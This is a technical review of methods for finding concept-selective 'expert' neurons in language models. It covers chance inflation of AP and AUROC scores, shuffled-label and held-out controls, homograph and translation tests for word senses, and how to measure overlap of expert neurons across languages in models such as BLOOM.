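Three positives and three negatives can be ranked in 20 different orders of labels, and only one puts every positive above every negative. A neuron that responds at random therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of an AP of 1, and among 414,720 random neurons, more than 20,000 would score as perfect detectors of lead. With ten positives and ten negatives there are 184,756 orders, and about two random neurons would still have an AP of 1.

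With larger sets, a perfect score by luck is practically impossible, but the best score is still inflated. If all 414,720 neurons responded at random and independently, the luckiest would have an AUROC of about 0.69 with 100 sentences of each kind, and about 0.64 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. Luck would not produce an AP anywhere near 0.95 on the second set. But the 2020 size limits allowed a set with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives, where chance AP is already 0.91 and the luckiest neuron would come close to 0.95.

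Luck can also inflate the scores of good neurons. Suppose a thousand neurons would all have an AUROC of 0.90 given unlimited text. With 100 positives, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the highest may be several hundredths too high. The ranking is then largely noise, and another sample would put a different neuron first. The Apple group's procedure uses the same sentences to select a neuron and to score it, so it doesn't remove this inflation.

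To remove this selection bias, the researcher ranks the neurons on one half of the data and reports their scores on the other half. Sentences from the same article are too similar to separate, so each article should go entirely to one half, and all translations of an English sentence should stay together. Dividing by Wikipedia category is a stricter and more informative test. If a neuron chosen on sentences from chemistry articles still detects lead in articles about church roofs, it is probably not just detecting chemistry.

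Shuffling the labels tests whether the search has found anything at all. The researcher takes the saved table of maxima, randomly reassigns the "positive" and "negative" labels among the sentences, rescores every neuron and records the best score. Repeating this a hundred or more times shows how high the best score gets by chance. Because the activations stay the same, the test accounts for many neurons behaving alike, which the calculation that treats neurons as independent does not.

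The right comparison is between the best real score and the best shuffled score or, for a list of 500 neurons, between the 500th real score and the 500th shuffled one. The usual mistake is to compare each neuron only with its own shuffled scores, which at the conventional 5 per cent level would let about 20,000 of 414,720 useless neurons pass by chance.

Shuffling cannot reveal that a neuron detects the wrong thing, such as chemistry, because the neuron does distinguish the two sets. An ordinary random split will not reveal it either, because both halves have the same bias.

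### Expert sets and human judgements of similarity

The rankings can also be checked against evidence from outside the model. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the Apple group's search to identify experts for everyday concepts such as "cat", and compares the results with people's judgments of how similar those concepts are. The idea is that if "cat" and "dog" share many experts while "cat" and "jacket" share few, the expert sets contain information about meaning. The comparison requires no assumption about what any individual neuron does.

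Each concept had 400 positive sentences and 1,000 negative ones, so chance AP is 0.29. The expert sets agreed best with human judgements when a neuron needed an AP of only 0.5 to count as an expert. Unlike an AUROC of 0.5, this is well above chance, and with 1,400 sentences a neuron is very unlikely to reach it by luck.

Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the expert sets matched human judgements as well as people match each other, and did significantly better than word embeddings, sentence embeddings and sparse autoencoder features. The results were also stable across datasets and models. Across models, this must mean that the pattern of similarities was stable, since neuron 500 in one network does not correspond to neuron 500 in another.

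The experiments included Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. Concepts from the same domain tended to share experts, but a general term such as "vehicle" shared fewer with specific terms such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle" than those terms shared with each other. As a control, the researchers applied the shuffled-label test to relations between concepts instead of to sentences. When they assigned general terms to random words, so that "animal" went with words like "jacket" and "liver", the hierarchy disappeared.

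A lenient threshold should work best because it admits the neurons that similar concepts share, such as those that respond to pets or to animals in general. If a stricter threshold leaves "cat", "dog" and "jacket" with seven experts each, "cat" may well have no experts in common with either of the other two, so the measure cannot tell the pairs apart. The success of *ExpertLens* is therefore evidence that large sets of moderately selective neurons reflect relations between meanings, but not much evidence that any one of those neurons stands for "cat".

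Sentences about cats and dogs also tend to describe the same situations, so a neuron that responds to living rooms could contribute to the match. But word embeddings learn from the same regularities in text and did worse, so shared context is probably not the whole explanation.

The threshold also affects which layers appear to contain the most experts. In the largest Pythia model, the number of MLP experts generally rose with depth at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 there were more in the earlier layers, as in the 2020 study. Claims that a model's concepts are in its early or late layers therefore mean little without the threshold. The set of experts also settled later in training when the experts were more selective.

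### A scale for each neuron

AP barely distinguishes the highest-scoring neurons, because many of them score close to 1. It also doesn't measure how much the list would change with another sample. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) offers an alternative for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code. The concepts are 188 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" that begins a loop.

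Wilam starts from the premise that a neuron's response to a concept is always a response to some population of examples, which the researcher has chosen, knowingly or not. A few hand-written templates hold everything around the concept constant, while passages from a corpus, such as the OneSeC sentences, leave it all uncontrolled. Wilam therefore lists every property of the surroundings that might matter (names, length, nesting, neighbouring commands), measures how often each value occurs in 253,398 public Python files, and generates examples at those rates, logging every choice.

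The generator produces a set A, in which the word has its intended role, and a set B, in which the same word appears outside that role, for example inside a comment, among similar neighbours. A set C of ordinary code establishes how each neuron normally behaves. Wilam reads each neuron at one position, the first token of the target, and converts its activation x to

z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and spread at that kind of position in ordinary code. A neuron's score is its mean z over set A minus its mean z over set B. The list of all 147,456 scores is the concept's profile.

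A score of 2 means the neuron's response to the role exceeds its response to the word alone by twice the neuron's ordinary spread. The score is scaled this way because a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.2 but negligible for one that varies by 10. Unlike AP, the score reflects the size of the difference, has no upper limit, and is negative when the neuron responds less to the role than to the word alone.

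To measure how much of a profile is due to chance, Wilam generated the examples twice, each time with 720 prompts in set A and 720 in set B. The two profiles of a construct had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means that they point the same way. For most constructs, a few dozen prompts gave nearly the full result. To compare lists of neurons, Wilam took the top 5 per cent for each construct. Two random lists of that length overlap by 5 per cent, while the lists from the two draws for "for" overlapped by 87 per cent. These two figures serve as a floor and a ceiling for judging other overlaps.

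Wilam then ran two null tests to check that the method doesn't produce profiles when there is no real difference to find. The first shuffled the labels of sets A and B, and the second split a single set in half and treated the halves as A and B. For the 31 constructs tested, the real profile was typically more than ten times as large as the 95th percentile of either null, and never less than six times. But even in a network with random weights, the two draws gave profiles with a cosine of about 0.71, so agreement between samples can come partly from the examples and the architecture, without any learning.

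The closest parallel to word senses is the Python word "for", which can begin a loop or appear in an expression that builds a list. The top neurons for these two uses overlapped by about 26 per cent, five times the chance level but less than a third of the ceiling. The model evidently processes the two uses differently but with something in common, as one might expect for the senses of "lead".

#### From Python to "lead"

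Much of the method would transfer directly. Set A would be sentences about the metal, set B sentences about a lead in a race, and set C ordinary text in the same language, so that each neuron has a separate scale for English and for German. The null tests and the untrained network would work equally well with AP, without adaptation. An untrained copy of BLOOM would be particularly useful for showing how high a neuron can score just because the word "lead" is present.

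The two draws would need to be more independent than Wilam's, which both used the same eight basic patterns for each construct and varied only the surroundings. Wilam found that the disagreement between those draws understated the real uncertainty. Drawing both samples for a word sense from the same few Wikipedia articles would repeat this mistake.

Controlling the context would be harder. When Wilam changed the proportions of the logged properties, the profile typically moved more than twice as far as between the two draws. The generator also failed to match the neighbouring commands in sets A and B for eight constructs, and correcting this for "with" moved the profile more than five times the distance between draws. Matching was this difficult even in a formal language with a complete grammar, and sentences about smelters and cyclists will differ much more. Confirming that "lead" means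 the metal also takes a person or another model, while a parser can confirm that a "for" begins a loop.

Reading the neuron at a fixed position can miss the decisive context, which may come after the word, as in the church roof example. A researcher could write sentences that settle the meaning before "lead" appears, or read the neuron at the end of the sentence, though by then it may be responding to something else.

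In English, the subtraction cancels the response to the spelling, because "lead" is in both sets. This fails in German, where set A contains "Blei" and set B contains "Führung", so the difference between the sets includes everything that distinguishes the two words. German has its own homographs, such as "Schloss", which means both a castle and a lock, but English has a different word for each of those meanings. Cancelling the word in both languages would require two meanings that share a spelling in each language, and such pairs are rare.

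## Checking whether a neuron follows the meaning or the word

A neuron that passes the held-out and shuffled-label tests for the lender sense of "bank" might respond to lenders, to the word "bank" in any sense, or to any mention of money.

### The first homograph results

Homograph concepts should exclude neurons that only detect the word, and Suau and colleagues found very few neurons that passed. At their threshold of 0.985, none of the ten models acquired more than 17 of the 297 homographs, or 5.72 per cent. Both sizes of BERT, an early text model from Google, acquired 17, as did DistilBERT, a compressed version with 66 million parameters. GPT-2 Large acquired 10 and the smallest GPT-2 only 4.

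These counts probably understate how many homographs have a neuron for one sense. A few label errors can keep even a perfect detector below the threshold. With 20 wrong sentences among 500 positives, and 1,000 negatives, its AP is only about 0.98. Label errors could also explain why three models of very different sizes all stopped at exactly 17, although their counts for sense concepts ranged from 14 to 101. GPT-2's lower counts need another explanation, perhaps that it processes text only from left to right.

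The group's comparison of expert lists is more encouraging. They listed the top 1 per cent of RoBERTa-Large's units for each concept, about 2,200, and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Two random lists would score about 0.005. The list for a chair to sit on overlapped most with those for table (0.46), bed (0.36) and cup (0.34). The list for a professor's chair overlapped most with those for fellow (0.37), director (0.30) and administration (0.24), excluding the homograph concept that contrasts the two senses of chair.

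Neither sense of "chair" was among the other's five closest concepts, so their overlap was at most 0.24, meaning they shared less than 40 per cent of their units. If the lists consisted mainly of units that detect the word "chair", the two senses should have been each other's closest match. However, units that detect a topic would explain this pattern as well as units that detect a meaning, since chairs and tables are found in the same rooms. The entry for "fellow" is also odd, because WordNet defines that sense as a companion. OneSeC probably gave the label to sentences about academic fellows. If so, the overlap reflects the topic of those sentences rather than the sense they were supposed to illustrate.

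### Comparing the effects of word and meaning

A neuron that is active for both lenders and riversides may only be detecting the word "bank", even though it looks polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. It compared pairs of English sentences in four conditions, illustrated here with "bank".

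| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" the lender and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

For each sentence, they recorded the MLP activations at the last token of the target word. They then measured how similar the two patterns in a pair were, mainly by cosine similarity. Their lexical contribution ratio is

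R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

where M is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. If a shared word adds w to the similarity, a shared meaning adds m, and the two effects simply add up, then R equals (w − m)/(w + m). A ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means that only the word contributes. The word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2, so even a ratio of 0.45 corresponds to a share of about 73 per cent.

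The sentences came from SemCor, a corpus in which people labelled the word senses. The set covered 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses and 5 to 15 sentences per sense. Only 251 had a usable synonym. The nine models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 70 billion.

In all nine models, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest model, the averages were 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, and the ratio was 0.45. The ratio generally fell with depth, from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, but it stayed above zero in every layer of every model.

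The design is somewhat biased towards the word. It reads activations at the word itself, where the word's vector has just entered the model. The Apple group's sentence maximum can also reflect a later response to the context. WordNet synonyms are also rarely exact, which lowers the score for shared meaning. The token vectors already had ratios between 0.71 and 0.89 before any layer processed them. The first layer exceeded this baseline in the left-to-right models, but later layers were mostly well below it. The models therefore seem to represent the word first and its meaning gradually over later layers.

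Other evidence supports this. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, gave GPT-2 pairs of sentences, such as one about astronauts in "space" and one about the "space" between someone's teeth. The most active sparse autoencoder feature differed between the two sentences more often in deeper layers, and more often for the attention part than for the MLP. Riemenschneider and Frank found that the top neurons of an untrained BLOOM model, which can only use overlap between words, were concentrated in the first layer.

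The most worrying result for anyone using OneSeC comes from Ait Hou and Hwa, who repeated the experiment on Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns. GPT-2's ratio was 0.98 in the first layer and still 0.57 in the last.

### How many neurons distinguish two senses

To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a sense selectivity index for each neuron j and word:

SSIⱼ = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

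Here μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's mean activations for the two senses, and σ is its typical spread within a sense. A neuron counted as sense-selective if the index was above 2, and as sense-blind if the index was below 0.5 and the neuron's activation was above the median.

Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons in any layer of GPT-2 or BERT were sense-selective. The highest reported figure is 1.8 per cent, in the first layer of a Pythia model. Some of these neurons may have been selected by chance. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3 per cent of neurons with no preference will score above 2 when there are five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03 per cent will when there are ten. The average was ten, so many of the selective neurons probably do prefer one sense, but those for the words with the fewest sentences could all be due to chance.

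Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for word detectors without using the sense labels. They chose neurons that responded consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3 per cent of these were sense-blind and only 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. With ten sentences per sense, about 72 per cent of neurons that did not distinguish the senses at all would have an index below 0.5, so the result is close to what we would expect if hardly any of the word detectors distinguished the senses.

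Probes trained to tell the two senses apart were 91.1 per cent accurate with the selective neurons, 41.9 per cent with the blind ones and 68.9 per cent with random ones. Probes for the word itself were about equally accurate with all three groups, at around 85 per cent.

The gap between 91.1 and 41.9 per cent is probably inflated, because Ait Hou and Hwa do not report choosing the neurons on separate sentences. The lower figure is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This can happen when a probe trains on all the sentences but one and then classifies the one left out. If the two senses have equal averages, leaving out a sentence moves its own sense's average away from it, so the probe tends to misclassify it.

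The figure for random neurons suggests that many neurons carry a little information about meaning without being selective. In a separate test on the 20 ambiguous nouns, sense-blind neurons still identified the sense with 83.6 per cent accuracy in GPT-2, compared with 89.8 per cent for the most selective quarter. The name "sense-blind" is therefore too strong, although switching these neurons off affected the output less than switching off selective ones.

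In sparse autoencoders, between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. Not all of these features detect a particular word. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example, feature 5132 of a GPT-2 autoencoder, does not distinguish the senses of 232 different words and is active on 47.5 per cent of inputs. It responds alike to "church", "kick" and "cell", so it cannot be detecting any one of those words, although Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form.

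### What translation adds

The homograph test cannot rule out a neuron that requires both the word "lead" and a chemical context. Such a neuron distinguishes the metal from a lead in a race, but it would not detect the metal in Chinese text. Translation can reveal this dependence on the word if the words in the two languages look different, as "earthquake" and the Chinese "地震" do. "Animal" is spelled the same in English and Spanish, so detecting it in both languages adds little evidence that a neuron follows the meaning.

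Unrelated meanings can also have similar representations in a model because they share a word. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small Dutch-English models and controlled which words had one vector for both languages and which had a separate vector for each. Words with a single vector had similar internal representations in Dutch and English sentences, whether they were cognates with the same meaning, such as "winter", or false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch.

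In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 models, each on English and one of six other languages. In some of them, the two languages shared only tokens whose meanings differed. The models for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili then gave these shared tokens more similar representations across languages than they gave tokens with the same meaning. When the languages shared no tokens, tokens with matching meanings were still somewhat more similar than other tokens, so shared spelling is not the only source of similarity.

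Languages written in different scripts can still share tokens. Kallini and colleagues point out that Chinese and Arabic text contains English words, which were often the shared tokens whose meaning matched. Numerals and names in Latin letters can also appear in both languages.

Loanwords are a subtler problem. The Russian word for a bank that lends money is "банк", pronounced much like the English word. *RomanLens* (2025) describes how language models sometimes represent a word in Latin letters in their middle layers before writing it in another script. A neuron that responds to the spelling "bank" might therefore also respond to "банк". The metal sense of "lead" is a better test in Russian, because the Russian word, "свинец", sounds nothing like "lead".

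The clearest evidence that a model's features can stay similar when the spelling changes comes from Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the sparse autoencoder features active at the end of 30 sentences in several models. On the overlap measure that the Apple group used for "chair", the same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58 on average, a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.54, and unrelated sentences in different scripts scored 0.28.

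*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger study of 300 sentences, found an overlap of 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. Names and numbers may account for part of that difference, since only the paraphrases keep them.

A neuron that fails a translation test may still follow the meaning. Karne selected features that were active for the same sentence in English and Russian and had labels describing the sentence's content. In the deepest layer tested, they were inactive for 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases, but for 25.6 per cent of the Serbian versions in Latin letters and 34.6 per cent of those in Cyrillic. The selection favours English and Russian, but the two Serbian figures are directly comparable with each other. A feature can apparently follow a meaning in languages and scripts common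 in the training data but often miss it in others.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found an even stronger effect of script. The neurons most associated with Hindi in its own script were largely different from those most associated with Hindi in Latin letters. But the researchers selected these neurons for detecting a language, and script is an obvious clue to which language a text is in. Software-romanised Hindi is also less natural than either form of Serbian.

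Success in another script also doesn't prove that a neuron is independent of English. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) asked 16 models for five meanings of words in nine languages. Some answers were meanings that only the word's English translation has. For example, "cravate" is French for a necktie, but a model also used it for a rope, as if it had every meaning of the English word "tie". Depending on the model, 20 to 41 per cent of answers were invalid, and about 70 per cent of the invalid answers matched meanings in English dictionaries.

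A neuron that responds to "铅", the Chinese word for the metal lead, might be responding to its English translation, "lead", rather than to its meaning. If so, it should also respond to "领先", which means being in the lead.

### A check for a single neuron

The table shows what five kinds of neuron should do in five comparisons. "High" means the neuron ranks the first kind of sentence above the second, and "chance" means it does not distinguish them. Zinc is "锌" in Chinese, and the chemical symbols Pb and Zn serve as synonyms for lead and zinc.

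| The neuron responds to | "lead": metal vs race | "lead" (metal) vs "zinc" | "Pb" vs "Zn" | 铅 vs 锌 | 铅 vs 领先 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the spelling "lead" | chance | high | chance | chance | chance |
| "lead" in English text about metals | high | high | chance | chance | chance |
| metals in general | high | chance | chance | chance | high |
| the English word and all its translations | chance | high | unclear | high | chance |
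| the metal lead | high | high | high | high | high |

Only a neuron for the metal lead should score high on both the English homograph test and the Chinese comparison with zinc, so a check needs at least those two tests. The other tests help identify what a failed neuron responds to instead. Synonyms are useful when a model knows only one language well, but many words have none, and those that exist may appear mainly in one kind of text, as "Pb" does in technical writing.

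Drawing the zinc sentences from the same source as the lead sentences also helps to balance dates, numbers and names. But zinc sentences can't rule out a neuron for toxic metals, which would pass every test in the table and fail only when the negatives mention mercury or cadmium. In Chinese, a neuron for the character "铅" (lead) may also respond to stationery, because a pencil is "铅笔".

Replacing the word is a further test for neurons that follow the context. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, trained BERT on standard tests of word meaning with the target word hidden, and on many of them it did nearly as well as with the word visible. They expressed this as a ratio,

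(context only − no input) / (full input − no input)

where each term is the model's accuracy under that condition. A value near 1 means that the model gains almost nothing from seeing the word.

To apply the same idea to a neuron, the researcher replaces "lead" with "the material" in every metal sentence and "the position" in every race sentence, then measures how far the score falls towards chance. If the score doesn't fall, the neuron is responding to the surrounding words. But some contexts, such as a melting point of 327 degrees, identify the metal by themselves, so the test works best on sentences that would make just as much sense about another metal.

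If the two languages share a script, the researcher should also avoid cognates. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) includes lists of cognates, non-cognates and false friends for English paired with Spanish, French and German. Comparing the token sequences of the two translations will reveal any tokens they still share, including fragments of longer words.

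These tests are practical only for a short list of neurons, but a short list also leaves little room for high scores by luck. With 100 new sentences of each kind, the best of twenty neurons that don't distinguish the two kinds would typically have an AUROC of about 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the best of 414,720. Real neurons will often score between "chance" and "high", so reporting all five scores is better than giving a verdict. A neuron with 0.95 on the English homograph test and 0.70 on the Chinese comparison with zinc responds partly to the metal and partly to something specific to English.

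## Measuring whether languages share the same expert neurons

Riemenschneider and Frank compared whole lists of average precision scores, because checking neurons one at a time would take too long for 200 senses in many languages. For example, they compared the list for "earthquake" in Spanish with the one in Chinese. Each neuron has the same place in both lists, so the lists should be similar if the model uses the same neurons for earthquakes in both languages.

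### Three measures of agreement

The broadest measure is the Pearson correlation between the two lists,

r = Σ(aₘ − ā)(bₘ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₘ − ā)² × Σ(bₘ − b̄)²]

where aₘ and bₘ are neuron m's average precision in the two languages, ā and b̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all neurons. It needs no cutoff and takes account of neurons that carry only a little information about the concept. However, a few extreme neurons can dominate it. Suppose a model has about 98,000 neurons, and nearly all of them score around 0.1 with a random spread of 0.02 that is unrelated between languages. Each language also has 500 experts that score around 0.6. If the 500 are the same neurons in both languages, r is 0.76, although 99.5 per cent of the network shows no agreement at all. If only 83 are the same, r is 0.12. The opposite can also happen: thousands of slightly raised scores can produce a high correlation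 between languages whose best experts are all different.

Each pair of languages has one correlation per concept, and Riemenschneider and Frank averaged these using Fisher's transformation. They converted each r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], averaged the z values and converted the result back. The transformation stretches the scale near 1, so high correlations count for more. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.66 this way instead of 0.5, while 0.4 and 0.5 average to 0.45 either way. Riemenschneider and Frank warn that the result is an index of alignment, not a correlation.

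Expert overlap looks only at the top of the lists:

O = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / k

Here S₁ and S₂ are the sets of the top k neurons in each language, with k = 500. This measure is the easiest to interpret and the most relevant to clamping, which uses only the top neurons. But it counts a neuron that ranks 500th in Spanish and 501st in Chinese as unshared, and it ignores the order within the 500. Unreliable rankings also lower the score, even if the model uses the same neurons in both languages.

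Mutual information measures how much a neuron's score in one language reduces uncertainty about its score in the other:

I = ∬ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] da db

Nobody knows these probability densities, so Riemenschneider and Frank treated each neuron as a point with coordinates (a, b) and estimated the integral from the distances between neighbouring points. Mutual information can detect curved relationships that a correlation misses. But it doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so it would be just as high if the best detectors in English were reliably the worst in Spanish. For normally distributed scores with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.14 for both r = 0.5 and r = −0.5.

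In BLOOM-560M, the three measures rose and levelled off together. This shows that the trend does not depend on how one summarises the scores. However, all three measures use the same scores from the same translated sentences, so their agreement does not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

### How alignment changed during training

Riemenschneider and Frank calculated the measures at several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In BLOOM-560M, alignment was weak at step 1,000 and much stronger at step 100,000, then barely changed through step 400,000. BLOOM-7B1, with about seven billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

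BLOOM has too few checkpoints to show what happened during the rise, so they also trained a 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of web text in 16 languages. They saved it at every power-of-two step up to 131,072 and at every 5,000 steps. Early in training, the four languages in Cyrillic script separated from the twelve in Latin script. By step 512 that division was stronger, and languages had also begun to group by family. Germanic and Romance languages were more aligned with each other than either group was with Zulu, Xhosa, Shona and Swahili, although all use the Latin alphabet.

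Script also mattered in BLOOM-560M. Assamese and Bengali formed a small cluster, as did Hindi and Marathi, and there was a marked divide between languages that use the Latin alphabet and most others. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, Dravidian languages that each use a different script, were also strongly aligned. Shared spelling cannot explain that, but shared grammar might, or something less interesting, such as the tokenizer splitting words in all four languages into similarly small pieces.

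*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) found that the released checkpoint files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 of BLOOM-560M were identical, and excluded both. Riemenschneider and Frank kept the file for step 10,000. Keeping it is probably safe, because the checkpoint behaves like an early model. Its layers identify languages about as well as those at step 1,000 do, and quite unlike those at step 400,000.

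#### Where in the network languages agree

Early in training, the first layer had the most experts. By step 100,000, the proportion of experts was high in the first layers, dropped to a low point at layer 10, rose to two peaks in later layers and was low again in layer 24, the last. The overlap between languages was low in the early layers, despite their many experts, and highest in layers 10 to 17. Experts in the early layers probably detect particular words or pieces of words, which usually differ between languages.

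The overlap figures for single layers are harder to interpret than the overall figure because it is unclear how Riemenschneider and Frank selected the neurons in each layer. They divide the number of shared neurons in a layer by 500. If they chose a separate top 500 in each layer of 4,096 neurons, two random lists would overlap by 12 per cent. If they counted only the members of the overall top 500 that fall in that layer, a layer with few experts could never show a high overlap. The contrast between early and middle layers holds in either case, but the size of the overlap in a given layer means little without knowing which method they used.

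They also tested how easily a probe could identify the language of a text from each layer. They took 100 sentences per language, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and picked one random token from each. They then trained the probe, a simple classifier, on the model's vector at that position. At step 1,000, every layer of BLOOM-560M identified the language well. At step 400,000, accuracy was 57 per cent in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, then recovered to its earlier level by the last layer.

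The dip in the middle of the network roughly coincides with the layers where the experts overlap most, which suggests that these layers separate meaning from language to some extent. They still retain information about the language, since even 57 per cent is far above the few per cent expected from guessing among dozens of languages. The choice of the next word depends on that information, and the later layers recover it, possibly from other positions in the sentence.

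### How much overlap to expect by chance

At the later checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, two languages shared an average of about 83 of their top 500 neurons, or a sixth. Riemenschneider and Frank call this substantial given the "more than 200 million MLP parameters" they analysed, but that figure counts weights rather than the neurons being ranked.

The model has 24 layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. The MLP in each layer expands this fourfold to 4,096 neurons, for a total of 98,304 across all layers. Each neuron has 1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing weights, which gives 201 million weights and accounts for the figure in the paper. The paper's own smaller model has the same number of neurons because it also has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each.

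If two lists of 500 were random, each neuron on one list would have a 500 in 98,304 chance of being on the other. The expected number in common is

500 × 500 / 98,304 = 2.5

or half of one per cent of the list. The observed overlap is about 33 times as large. Two random lists would share ten or more neurons only about once in 3,000 attempts, so 83 cannot be a coincidence. Using the number of weights instead would give an expected overlap of about 0.001 neurons and exaggerate the result by a factor of 2,048.

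Experts are spread unevenly across the layers, which slightly raises the overlap expected by chance. But even if every expert in both languages were in layers 10 to 17, two random selections from those eight layers would share fewer than eight neurons.

### Why random lists are too easy to beat

The sentences are translations of the same English ones, so the 83 shared neurons could include many that respond to dates, place names, long sentences or the general subject of geology. Comparing the overlap with that of random lists only tests whether it is due to chance, so it doesn't rule out these other causes.

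Shuffling the labels while keeping translations matched would show how much overlap comes from using the same sentences. The researcher randomly reassigns the positive and negative labels in English and gives each translation the new label of its original. The new labels are meaningless, but a neuron that responds to the same sentences in Spanish and Chinese will match them about equally well in both languages. Any overlap above the random level of 2.5 therefore comes from the shared sentences. Shuffling each language separately would bring the overlap back down to about that level. As with single neurons, neither kind of shuffle can detect a topic that tends to appear with the real concept.

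A stronger control compares different concepts across languages, such as "earthquake" in Spanish and "joy" in Chinese. If those lists share 60 neurons, only about 23 of the 83 are specific to earthquakes, but if they share five, nearly all of the 83 are. A harder test compares related concepts, and the list of 200 senses includes suitable pairs such as "earthquake" and "aftershock", "politician" and "senator", and "forehead" and "eyebrow". Anyone who has saved the scores could make these comparisons without running the model again.

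The related concepts probably matter. In RoBERTa-Large, the Apple group's lists for a chair and a table had an overlap of 0.46 (units in both lists divided by units in either), meaning they shared about 63 per cent of their units. An overlap of one sixth is only 0.09 on the same measure. The models and list lengths differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but two related words in one language may well share many more experts than a word and its translation.

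The other improvement is to use sentences that are not translations of each other, ideally text originally written in each language. The strictest design would combine the two controls. It would use unrelated sentences in the two languages and test whether the Spanish list for "earthquake" is closer to the Chinese list for "earthquake" than to the Chinese list for "aftershock". It would also need an estimate of the highest overlap to expect, such as the overlap between lists produced from two halves of the English sentences. If those lists share only 250 neurons, then an overlap of 83 is a third of what is attainable rather than a sixth.

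Riemenschneider and Frank report none of these controls. Nobody seems to have published them for neurons that detect word senses, or to have replicated their study in another family of models. There is therefore much stronger evidence that languages share experts for a *topic* than for a *sense*.

*From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a mismatched control, though with whole sentences. It records which neurons are active for each of 100 sentences and their translations. A pair counts as aligned only if its two patterns are more similar to each other than either is to the pattern for any of the other 99 sentences in the opposite language. If the patterns were random, about one pair in 199 would pass. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, 73 per cent of pairs passed for English and German and 69 per cent for French and Chinese,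 but only 18 per cent for Italian and Uighur.

This is good evidence that neurons respond similarly to the same content in different languages, at least when the model has seen plenty of text in them. But a sentence and its translation also share names and numbers, so the test doesn't isolate meaning, let alone the sense of one word. Harder alternatives also lowered accuracy. When the task was to find each sentence's translation in both directions, accuracy for well-resourced languages was 87 per cent on one collection and 58 per cent on another, a gap Huang and colleagues attribute to the second collection having more sentences with similar meanings. Comparing "earthquake" with "aftershock" might likewise make experts appear less shared across languages.

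### Sharing in other models

Studies of grammar have avoided the problem of parallel text. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) used treebanks, collections of grammatically labelled sentences that generally differ from language to language. They covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as number and tense. For each category and language, a probe selected the 50 most informative dimensions in the last layer of each of three multilingual models. On average, two languages shared about 20 per cent of these dimensions.

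Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to the residual stream of BLOOM models. In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, the overlap between languages, averaged across layers, was 7 per cent for case, 8 per cent for mood and 15 per cent for tense, and higher for number and gender. The overlap expected by chance is much higher in both of these studies than in the study of word senses, because each list includes a larger share of the units it is drawn from.

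| What the units detect | Model | List and pool | Average overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | BLOOM-560M | 500 of 98,304 | about 17% | 0.5% |
| Grammar | mBERT and XLM-R | 50 of 768 or 1,024 | about 20% | 4.9–6.5% |
| Case | BLOOM-560M | 50 of 1,024 | 7% | 4.9% |
| Tense | BLOOM-560M | 50 of 1,024 | 15% | 4.9% |

The word-sense result and the first grammar result show nearly the same amount of sharing when overlap is corrected for chance with (O − c)/(1 − c), where O is the observed overlap and c is the chance level. The corrected figures are 16 per cent for word senses and between 14 and 16 per cent for grammar. Dividing by chance instead gives 33 times the chance level for word senses and only three or four times for grammar. These ratios are misleading because the highest possible ratio depends on the chance level. A list of 50 from 768 cannot exceed 15 times chance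 even if the languages share everything.

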